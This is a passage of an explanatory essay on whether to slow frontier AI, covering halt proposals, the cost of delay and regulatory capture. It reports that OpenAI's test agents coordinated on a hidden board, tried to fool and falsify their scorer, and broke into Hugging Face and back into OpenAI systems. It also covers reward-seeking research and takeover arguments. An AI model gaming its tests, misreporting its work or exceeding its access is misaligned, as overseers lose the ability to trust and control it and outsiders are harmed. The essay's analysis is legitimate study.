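Many people find this proposal tolerable because it allows continued use of existing models, but that allowance may already be out of date. Barnett would permit such use because he thinks today's systems are not catastrophically dangerous. Yet his definition of catastrophically dangerous includes any model that can substantially help to build a directly harmful successor, and AI companies now use their models for much of their research. If any current model meets that definition, inspectors would have to monitor its use too, including on small clusters of chips, which would make a halt far more intrusive than the one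 MIRI designed.

### If someone cheats

A country might secretly continue development during a halt while others complied. Barnett acknowledges that governments might stockpile chips before an agreement took effect, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. MIRI replies that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research, so a large secret project would be hard to hide. A smaller one would progress more slowly than today's open race.

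This reply is reasonable for the first years, but it weakens if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might eventually have to either tolerate the risk of a secret project or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

### Stored-up compute

Some of the sharpest objections came from a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many participants took the danger from AI seriously. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that the organisers could not find anybody to defend the six-month pause proposed in that year's open letter. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause would leave the world roughly where it started, except for a problem called compute overhang.

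Compute overhang is computing power that builds up while developers cannot use it for training. Suppose that each year new chips allow the largest training run to grow fourfold and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful. After a two-year halt on training alone, the first new run could have 16 × 9 = 144 times the effective compute of the last one before the halt. Researchers might then face all at once the new faults they might otherwise have caught earlier, in models of intermediate size.

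A ban on research would remove the algorithmic part and reduce the jump to sixteenfold. Governments could deal with the rest by raising the limit in steps, so that developers passed through the intermediate sizes. A halt might also lead companies to buy fewer chips, though they would still want them for running existing models.

These replies work for a halt that ends in an orderly way. If it collapsed, everyone could start the largest training run they could afford. Scher and colleagues chose to leave existing chips in place, which makes their halt easier to live with but more dangerous if it fails. They recognise that a country with chips could break out of the halt quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time this takes to a decade or more, but people would lose the use of existing models.

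### Ending a halt

A halt that ends only on proof of safety might never end. People most fear systems that would hide their intentions from examiners, and it is hard to imagine a test that could rule out such deception. MIRI's conditions have a related difficulty. If the hardest alignment problems appear only in very capable systems, researchers cannot build a record of solving them while such systems are forbidden. They could learn a lot from existing models, but the final step would still depend on theory or on cautious experiments in the monitored project.

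The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that governments would probably never achieve a global pause that worked, and that the institutions needed to enforce one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. Scher and colleagues agree that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers. They think the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first obedient superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared control between countries as safeguards.

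Alexander saw a limit to how long any halt could last. In a passage reproduced on the wiki page *Nora Belrose*, he wrote that technology would eventually let people train AI on almost any computer, and that governments would then have to ban computing, restrict it ever more tightly or accept AI. He could still imagine a halt gaining a few decades, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended that position in the debate.

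During those decades, people would go without whatever advanced AI could have done, including medical advances. MIRI answers that people can still collect most of those benefits later if they survive. That is true of humanity as a whole, although patients who die waiting for a treatment would miss out on it.

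## The case against slowing

The most direct objection to slowing down is that some of the patients who die waiting for a treatment would live if AI arrived sooner. This counts against Amodei's version as well as a halt. Opponents also argue that China would carry on, that the rules would protect the companies already in the lead, and that speed is the wrong thing to regulate. The people who make these objections agree on little else. President Trump calls the danger a hoax, while some of those who object to regulating speed expect AI to transform society.

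### Lives lost to delay

Suppose AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of all deaths worldwide. A one-year delay would then result in 6 million more deaths. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than 6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points.

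This break-even point rises with the length of the delay and with the number of deaths AI would prevent:

| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Cut in risk needed to justify one year | Cut needed to justify two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0.0125 points | 0.025 points |
| 6 million | 0.075 points | 0.15 points |
| 60 million | 0.75 points | 1.5 points |

About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so the bottom row assumes that AI would prevent nearly all deaths. Even then, a two-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 10% to below 8.5%. Counting lost wealth means the delay must reduce the risk somewhat more. If AI would add $4 trillion a year to world output, and a life is valued at $1 million, each year of delay would lose output equivalent to another 4 million lives, or 0.05 percentage points of risk.

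The threshold applies to the cut in risk, not to the risk itself, so these numbers are less favourable to delay than they look. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, a year of delay is justified if it removes even a hundredth of that risk. But if researchers learn nothing useful in that year, 6 million people die and the risk is still 10%. The same would be true if the risk were 50%. Delay could even raise the risk, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The argument therefore depends on whether delay reduces the risk at all, which can't be inferred from a high estimate of the danger.

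The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, has made the most detailed case for haste. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, which here is ordinary mortality. It counts only the interests of people who already exist. If someone with 40 years left could expect 1,400 after a successful operation, even a 97% chance of dying in surgery would roughly break even, because 3% of 1,400 is 42. Bostrom's simplest model also puts the break-even risk at 97%. He presents this as a result about life expectancy, not as a risk people should accept, but his more realistic models still often favour accepting a high risk.

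A patient would happily postpone surgery, however, if the surgeon was improving quickly. Bostrom's models allow for this. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to move fast towards highly capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His plan is closer to Amodei's position than to Trump's, since Amodei also wants to go slowly during the most dangerous stage, which he thinks AI has reached.

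Bostrom warned readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overall judgement would need to include important factors he had left out. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still read the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom left out future generations. In earlier work, he estimated that humanity could eventually number far more than 10²³ people if it spread through space. With 10²³ lives at stake, the break-even cut in risk falls to about 6 in 10¹⁷. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to letting such speculative numbers outweigh the interests of billions of living people. But the dispute about future people affects only the size of the break-even cut. *The standard case for delaying AI*, another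 essay on the forum, separates the claim that extinction outweighs everything else from the claim that delay makes extinction less likely. The second claim needs its own evidence, no matter how many future people are counted.

Supporters of pacing can reasonably reply that a year's delay at the frontier would probably not delay every medical benefit by a year. Amodei told a conference in September that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value they could get from AI even if development froze, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Hospitals and drug companies could keep pursuing the rest during a slowdown, though some cures presumably need a stronger model and would still come later.

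### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's first essay (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, adding that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He also thinks the government needs no new powers because it already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*.

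Much better AI could give a country better weapons, better cyberattacks and a richer economy, and if AI speeds up its own development, a short lead could become a long one. An American who is frightened of AI, and doesn't share Trump's belief that the danger is a hoax, might therefore still want the United States to develop it first.

Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind. If only American companies slowed to half speed, the Chinese would gain half a month every month and catch up after a year. Even if the Americans stopped completely, they would delay the first dangerous model by six months at most, because a Chinese company would then build it. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on technology, said in an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead."

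This is a strong argument against a long slowdown by one country, but a much weaker one against a short or joint slowdown. Amodei would limit American precautions to what the country's lead leaves time for, and use export controls to protect that lead. Zvi believes the lead is larger than Amodei thinks, and that China would be less likely to push the frontier much further after catching up. Trump assumes that China would refuse to slow down. Its foreign ministry has criticised "fearmongering" about AI, but that does not show what China would accept in a negotiation.

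Winning the race with China also helps only if the winner can control the AI it has built. Trump says that AI will decide the contest between the great powers. He also says that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world", in remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Both claims could be true if AI becomes an immensely powerful tool that obeys its owner, but the race is no evidence that it will obey.

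Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks's answer is that they expect the regulation to hurt somebody else.

### Protecting the companies in front

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them, often using those rules to keep competitors out. Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar who now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, has accused Anthropic of it since at least October 2025. Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Sacks accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering".

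Sacks responded to the September essay with "Go ahead," in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down today if their unreleased models scare them. In his view, they don't need a suspension of antitrust law or an approval process that replaces product liability. He added that if they refuse to slow down until Congress passes the rules they want, people will know what they really wanted.

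He argues that an audit costs roughly the same whether the company is large or small. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of the $33.2 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million. When Amodei published his legislative outline in November, Sacks objected that such fixed costs suit a big lab with one family of models but not the many small custom models that businesses use, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

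Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who enforces antitrust law as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He has a point whatever the companies' motives are, because competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly give customers less than competition would, and antitrust law exists to prevent such agreements.

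Anthropic has a lot to protect. Its revenue for those nine months was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). On 19 November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, the most ever in a stock market debut. It was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of that day, or $1.8 trillion including shares that staff and others have yet to receive (The Paypers, 2026, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*). Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. If weaker competition raised the company's value by 1%, they would gain about $1.5 billion.

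This gives Anthropic an obvious interest in rules that hold back challengers, but it doesn't show that the interest explains its warnings. Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for years, thinks Amodei and Clark mean what they say. The AI researcher Eli David, quoted by The Indian Express (2026), was more cynical. He claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI were delaying their listings to avoid disclosing their losses, and wanted a slowdown to cut training costs. Anthropic listed two months later, which counts against his theory, at least for Anthropic. A rule can entrench a company whether or not its founder is sincere, so it is better to judge the proposed rules by their likely effects.

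Amodei has a decent defence on that test. In August he told the investor Gavin Baker that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He cited SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported and that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He said pacing should slow the very best models and leave alone those catching up. If pacing worked that way, it would reduce the leaders' advantage rather than entrench it. A challenger four months behind would catch up in eight months while the leaders moved at half speed.

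If the challenger caught up, it would face the same audits, evaluators and waiting periods as Anthropic, with less money to pay for them, so it might still find it hard to overtake. The exemption for small models may not last. Safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, and if regulators acted on that worry, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

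Sacks's position is less hostile to slowing than it sounds. He says the two leading companies are far enough ahead to slow down without anyone else, but also that China would race ahead if America paused. Both claims can be true only if the lead is big enough for a modest slowdown but not for a long one. Amodei thinks the same, but they disagree about who should enforce a slowdown. The weakness of Sacks's "go ahead" is that a company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again when a competitor gets close. Amodei said in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

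Dave Karpf, an academic who often critiques technology executives' manifestos, shares Sacks's suspicion but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would revise them if they got in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf isn't against slowing down. He thinks the current race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, and wants the government to set and enforce the rules without industry influence. He points out that bank supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them.

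The November outline addresses only part of this criticism. It would make evaluators compulsory and let regulators block a training run, but Congress would still be starting from a draft by the head of one of the companies it meant to regulate. The agency that set the thresholds would also need experts, many of whom work for those companies or hope to.

The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, makes a similar complaint about countries instead of companies. It described Amodei's plan as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The language is overheated, but the plan does aim to keep America ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the United States' lead, and he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. He argues that an authoritarian state should not have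 the most powerful AI. He may be right, but the Chinese government has little reason to join a slowdown that would leave it in second place.

### Regulating something other than speed

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, agrees that a company should slow down when its own model needs more work, but denies that companies need to do it together. In a post on 15 September, he argued that every company already has a duty and a reason to go no faster than safe training allows, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He argued that customers won't want an agent that ignores their instructions, and that a company whose model does harm faces large lawsuits. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to improve safety and security, without asking other companies to wait. He also said that Meta devotes most of its compute to serving people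 rather than to self-improving AI, and that other labs could do the same.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, holds much the same view. He said that a company with an unsafe product should stop and fix it, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

This argument has some merit. A company knows more about the faults in its own model than a regulator does, and a common limit on the pace of development would slow careful developers along with careless ones. Companies also have commercial incentives to fix faults. The July attack, for example, gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to make its agents more predictable.

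But customers mostly punish an agent for failing them, not for harming someone else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still being tested, and Hugging Face was not the customer. Liability is meant to cover such cases by making a company pay for the harm it does to outsiders, and it works well when the company can afford to pay. But a company worth $50 billion that causes $200 billion in damage can pay for at most a quarter of it, and nobody would be left to sue if the damage were human extinction.

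Lawsuits are also slow. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. If the claims were true, though, neither the market nor the threat of lawsuits prevented the harm, and the settlement came long after billions of people had started using the products. Amodei would keep liability and add regulation, which seems sensible for harms that a company could never pay for.

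Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, thinks the problem is companies' dishonesty, not the speed of development. The Indian Express reported that he blames harm on the people who build and deploy AI systems, and says companies mislead the public by describing models as if they escape or lie. He attributes the July attack to a badly engineered sandbox. He would not let regulators dictate what companies may build, but would require companies to disclose their models' architecture, training data and testing. He does not trust evaluators based inside the companies.

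McGraw's argument is most convincing when it concerns ordinary carelessness. A company that develops AI slowly can still build a bad sandbox, and outside engineers who could read about the test set-up might spot the flaw before an agent did. Disclosure is less useful for faults that the developer doesn't understand either. Even a complete description of a model's design and data would not let anyone predict everything it will do, and publishing the design would give rivals some of the best ideas for making models more capable. Better engineering also takes time, so if the companies were as careless as McGraw says, some of them would have to slow down to do it.

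Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a broader reason to look beyond speed. They think people and organisations, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how fast AI changes the world. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and on open-ended ones. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

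Resilience is the ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. A hospital that repairs its software quickly and keeps working backups is safer from any hacker, whether a criminal, a foreign government or a swarm of agents. Resilience has considerable advantages over pacing, because it does not require anyone to measure frontier AI or sign a treaty with China, and its protection would remain if a slowdown collapsed.

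Relying on resilience is difficult because institutions change slowly. If capabilities keep improving quickly, attackers may get better tools before the hospital has finished its repairs. For this reason, Altman argued for slowing down to give society time to "harden". Organisations also can't always choose when AI affects them. A hospital can take years to decide whether to let AI read its scans, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without it having to adopt anything. Resilience also can't help with a disaster that leaves nobody to recover.

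Kapoor and his co-authors' view of institutions also weakens the argument that delaying AI would lose lives. If hospitals, drug regulators and employers are what hold back the benefits of AI, a year's delay in the next model would lead to far fewer than 6 million deaths, and speeding up those institutions might save more people than speeding up the models.

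## What unplanned agent behaviour shows

Over a few days in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and both people who want to slow AI down and people who don't cite the incident. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), which describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned.

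### The test

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking because it wanted to measure their full hacking ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from each other and the internet.

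Many of the tasks had no solution. The test's developers hadn't intended this, but Wijk and colleagues explain that it is hard to tell whether a flaw in a program is enough to break into it. The developers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

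OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on 7 and 8 July, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of those later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with more safeguards.

### From a request for help to an attack

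On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that other agents were using the same internal software service. It left a note there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon had a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They held back because they had read a paper about the test and believed that a second program would check their records and disqualify cheats. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have had full marks within hours, but they spent days trying to deceive the program they expected to check them.

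On the morning of 9 July, a new agent arrived with the same task as the message board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent began organising the others. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that took them often passed parts of the work on. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that led back to the new agent. The agents on the board also developed rules about who owned shared equipment and who could veto an action, but these didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and then went ahead.

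Some of the experiments could end the run of any agent that tried them. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer announced a test and never reported back, and the others warned each other not to repeat it.

Amodei's picture of agents sacrificing themselves for the group is partly right, since some agents wrote that helping the others would be altruistic because they would gain nothing themselves. But many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they weren't supposed to have. One of them, with a very large budget left, reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that had first proposed one of these experiments dropped its own attempt because it risked failing its task. When Wijk and colleagues had a model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the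 attack during its busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scoring and only 21 mentioned helping others (an agent could have several motives).

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research into the scoring. Agents hoped the site held useful data about the test. On 10 July one of them found and shared working login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents found a way into the company's own servers, and hundreds dropped other work to join. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part, and about 700 in all. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the agents' motive was to find the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer,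 because many were already sure their tasks had no answer.

### What the agents knew, and whom they told

Agents write out their reasoning as they work, and this text is the main evidence for what they knew. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but such scruples rarely changed what they did. One agent noted the problem and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed.

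Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for any attempt to warn a person and found none. Between three and six agents briefly considered warning someone. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. At least one raised an alarm on the message board, where only other agents would read it.

At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own work, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. They nearly always targeted the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. OpenAI says nothing it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered output in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The alterations they found were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler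 ones.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, probably because some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

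The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search them. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. This matters little for the main events, since the messages survive and Hugging Face found traces of the same break-in, but more for the claims about motives and about how rarely agents tried to hide from people.

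### Two months of missed signs

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own chronology bears this out:

- 12 May: During a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others began finding such notes and adding to them.
- 26 May: Agents reached the internet through the shared software service. Around the same time an internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.
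- 27 June: A security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
- 4 July: The agents' activity knocked the service out. The next day staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it.
- 7 July: After two days of repairs, cybersecurity tests resumed.

The repairs erased the old messages, but the research model kept what it had learned. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents had an unplanned message board and a route to the internet. By the day after the tests resumed, its agents had built a new board by a different method and reached the internet again.

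*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, treats all this as a failure of monitoring and governance. That fairly describes the weeks after 27 June, when staff knew about the board and let the test run, but it does not explain why agents kept building boards.

### How reward teaches a model to cheat

Training by trial and reward strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Suppose a model works honestly in 99 attempts out of 100 and cheats in one, and that the cheat always succeeds. If honest attempts succeed half the time, there will be about 50 honest successes for each successful cheat, and training will mostly strengthen honest work. If the task is impossible, honest attempts never score, so training can reward only the cheat, however rare it was at first.

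OpenAI found this pattern when it reviewed its training runs. One agent had to recreate a program it wasn't allowed to see, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. Cheating increased over the runs that contributed to the research model, and in at least one of them agents also probed off-limits systems more often. Agents sent each other unauthorised messages about as often as before, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, increased sharply.

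The same process helps to explain why the agents pooled their efforts. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official messaging tool, and it believes the habit carried over to settings without it. The habit was useful because hundreds of agents faced the same obstacle, and a trick that one of them found could work for all.

This still leaves open whether a model learns separate tricks or something more general, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Researchers call this general tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

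*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows its developers or its grader. The researchers further trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy learned that graders reward finishing a task at any cost, whereas OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The second learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. If the model follows its developers, the first copy should keep the promise more often than the second, and if it follows its grader, the second should keep it more often.

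The researchers ran this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in one training run. These are the rates at which the copies broke their promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest mainly when it thought honesty would score well. The grader's influence also tended to grow on harmless questions of coding style, while the influence of users, developers and an invented EU law stayed roughly flat. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a check on models that Redwood had deliberately trained to cheat. In one, the gap on a coding-style question rose from 33 to 86 points. In another, which had learned to cheat less strongly,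 the gap changed far less, as it should if the method works.

These results come from one company's model, in versions without the safety training that would normally come before release. On 4 December, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the experiment did not produce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results could be right, but reward-seeking can't yet be called an automatic result of such training.

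The variety of tasks in training may affect when a model develops a habit of working out what the grader wants. Suppose a company has enough compute for 10,000 practice attempts. If it spreads them evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has up to 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If it spreads them over 1,000 kinds, the trick has up to ten. Working out what the grader wants can earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts either way, so greater variety favours that habit. *Physics of RL* reached this conclusion from a simplified mathematical model. In December Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, described in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They tested it on training runs, and it also predicts that more varied training, for the same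 compute, favours strategies that work everywhere. This is awkward for developers, because varied training is also how they make a model generally useful.

### Other incidents and other models

The July attack had precedents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 counted 44 incidents, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents too. Some break-outs happened in Anthropic's tests, so it is hard to blame all the incidents on one company's sandbox. But a count depends on what companies notice and choose to report, and it can't show how often agents misbehave without the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

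The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security start-up Gray Swan, records how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the companies' strongest models are near the low end. So cheating does not simply rise with capability, and how a developer trains a model seems to matter a great deal.

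Low rates are less reassuring when many agents are working. If each of 100 agents independently had a 0.8% chance of cheating, at least one would cheat about 55% of the time. With 1,000 agents it would be almost certain. In July, hundreds of agents soon had login details that a single agent had found. Højmark and colleagues also worry that a reward-seeking model may do well on a test of its honesty because it recognises the test. Gray Swan's figures can't show how much of Astra's good behaviour comes from recognising tests.

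### What "emergent" means

OpenAI calls the agents' message board emergent, which is accurate in the sense that nobody designed or asked for it. The word causes confusion because it can also wrongly suggest that the behaviour came out of nowhere. OpenAI had trained the model to persist and collaborate, had accidentally rewarded some of its cheating, and had then given it impossible tasks and a service that it shared with thousands of others. The security researcher Gary McGraw similarly objects to talk of models escaping or lying because it makes a company's decisions sound like its product's actions.

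Some people use the word for abilities that a group has and its members lack. Wijk and colleagues think the board achieved things that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. For example, an agent's run ends when it submits its work, so it can never learn from the result, but a group can learn from the members that submit first. This adds to the danger, and a company that tests its agents one at a time would miss it.

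In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code began to give harmful advice on all sorts of subjects, which they called "emergent misalignment". If cheating at tests spread in the same way, the July agents might have been dangerous in every setting. A study by Anthropic's Richard Qi and colleagues suggests that cheating need not spread so far. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, they trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks they could find, and it readily hacked and cheated in tests. Outside tests, it was no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded, and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it had refused to do.

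That is reassuring about ordinary conversations but less so about agents, which companies train and test almost entirely on scored tasks. It also means that a model's good conduct in one setting is poor evidence of how it will behave in another.

### A warning of takeover or a badly built test

Cotra sees the attack as a warning of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. She made the underlying argument in 2022 in *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover*. Training rewards a model for what looks good to whoever scores it, so a capable model learns to do whatever scores well, including deceiving the scorer. Behaving well usually scores best while people can catch and correct the model, but taking control of the scoring may work better once the model can overpower them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking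 AIs* describes ways such motives could lead to human disempowerment, though it acknowledges that its analysis is speculative and that today's misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent.

McGraw and Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long argued for light regulation of new technology, think the test was badly built and the system did what it was told. They have a strong case about the test, which included impossible tasks, ran without the usual safeguards, and connected thousands of hacking agents to a shared service with weaknesses that OpenAI hadn't found.

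The claim that the agents did what they were told is much weaker. Their instructions limited them to one specified flaw, and many agents wrote that they were going beyond it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. It would be more accurate to say that the agents did what training had rewarded. That supports McGraw's view that the company was responsible, but it also means a company can unintentionally produce an agent that ignores its instructions.

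If McGraw and Thierer are right, this behaviour should become rare once tasks are solvable, sandboxes are secure and someone monitors the agents, even as models get stronger. Cotra's view implies that these measures should work for a while and then fail. Stronger agents would find new weaknesses to exploit, misbehave on ordinary tasks as well as impossible ones, and begin to hide their misbehaviour from people as well as from scoring programs.

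The evidence so far is mixed. Trouble was concentrated in 198 unsolved tasks, Astra rarely cheated, and there were almost no attempts to hide from people, all of which fits the engineering explanation. Some agents also just noted it and waited when Hugging Face cut off their access. Other evidence counts against that explanation. Cheating grew during training, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board joined an attack that many recognised as out of bounds, and the board was back by the day after OpenAI resumed its tests. The agents also tried to take over their own scoring, a small version of what Cotra predicted, although they did so to get a pass mark and showed no interest in power beyond that.

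The scope that OpenAI agreed with the investigators did not cover the most useful questions, which remain unanswered: whether the agents would have done something worse, whether what happened in July was part of a wider pattern, and how the behaviour arose in training.

### Slowing down or building better

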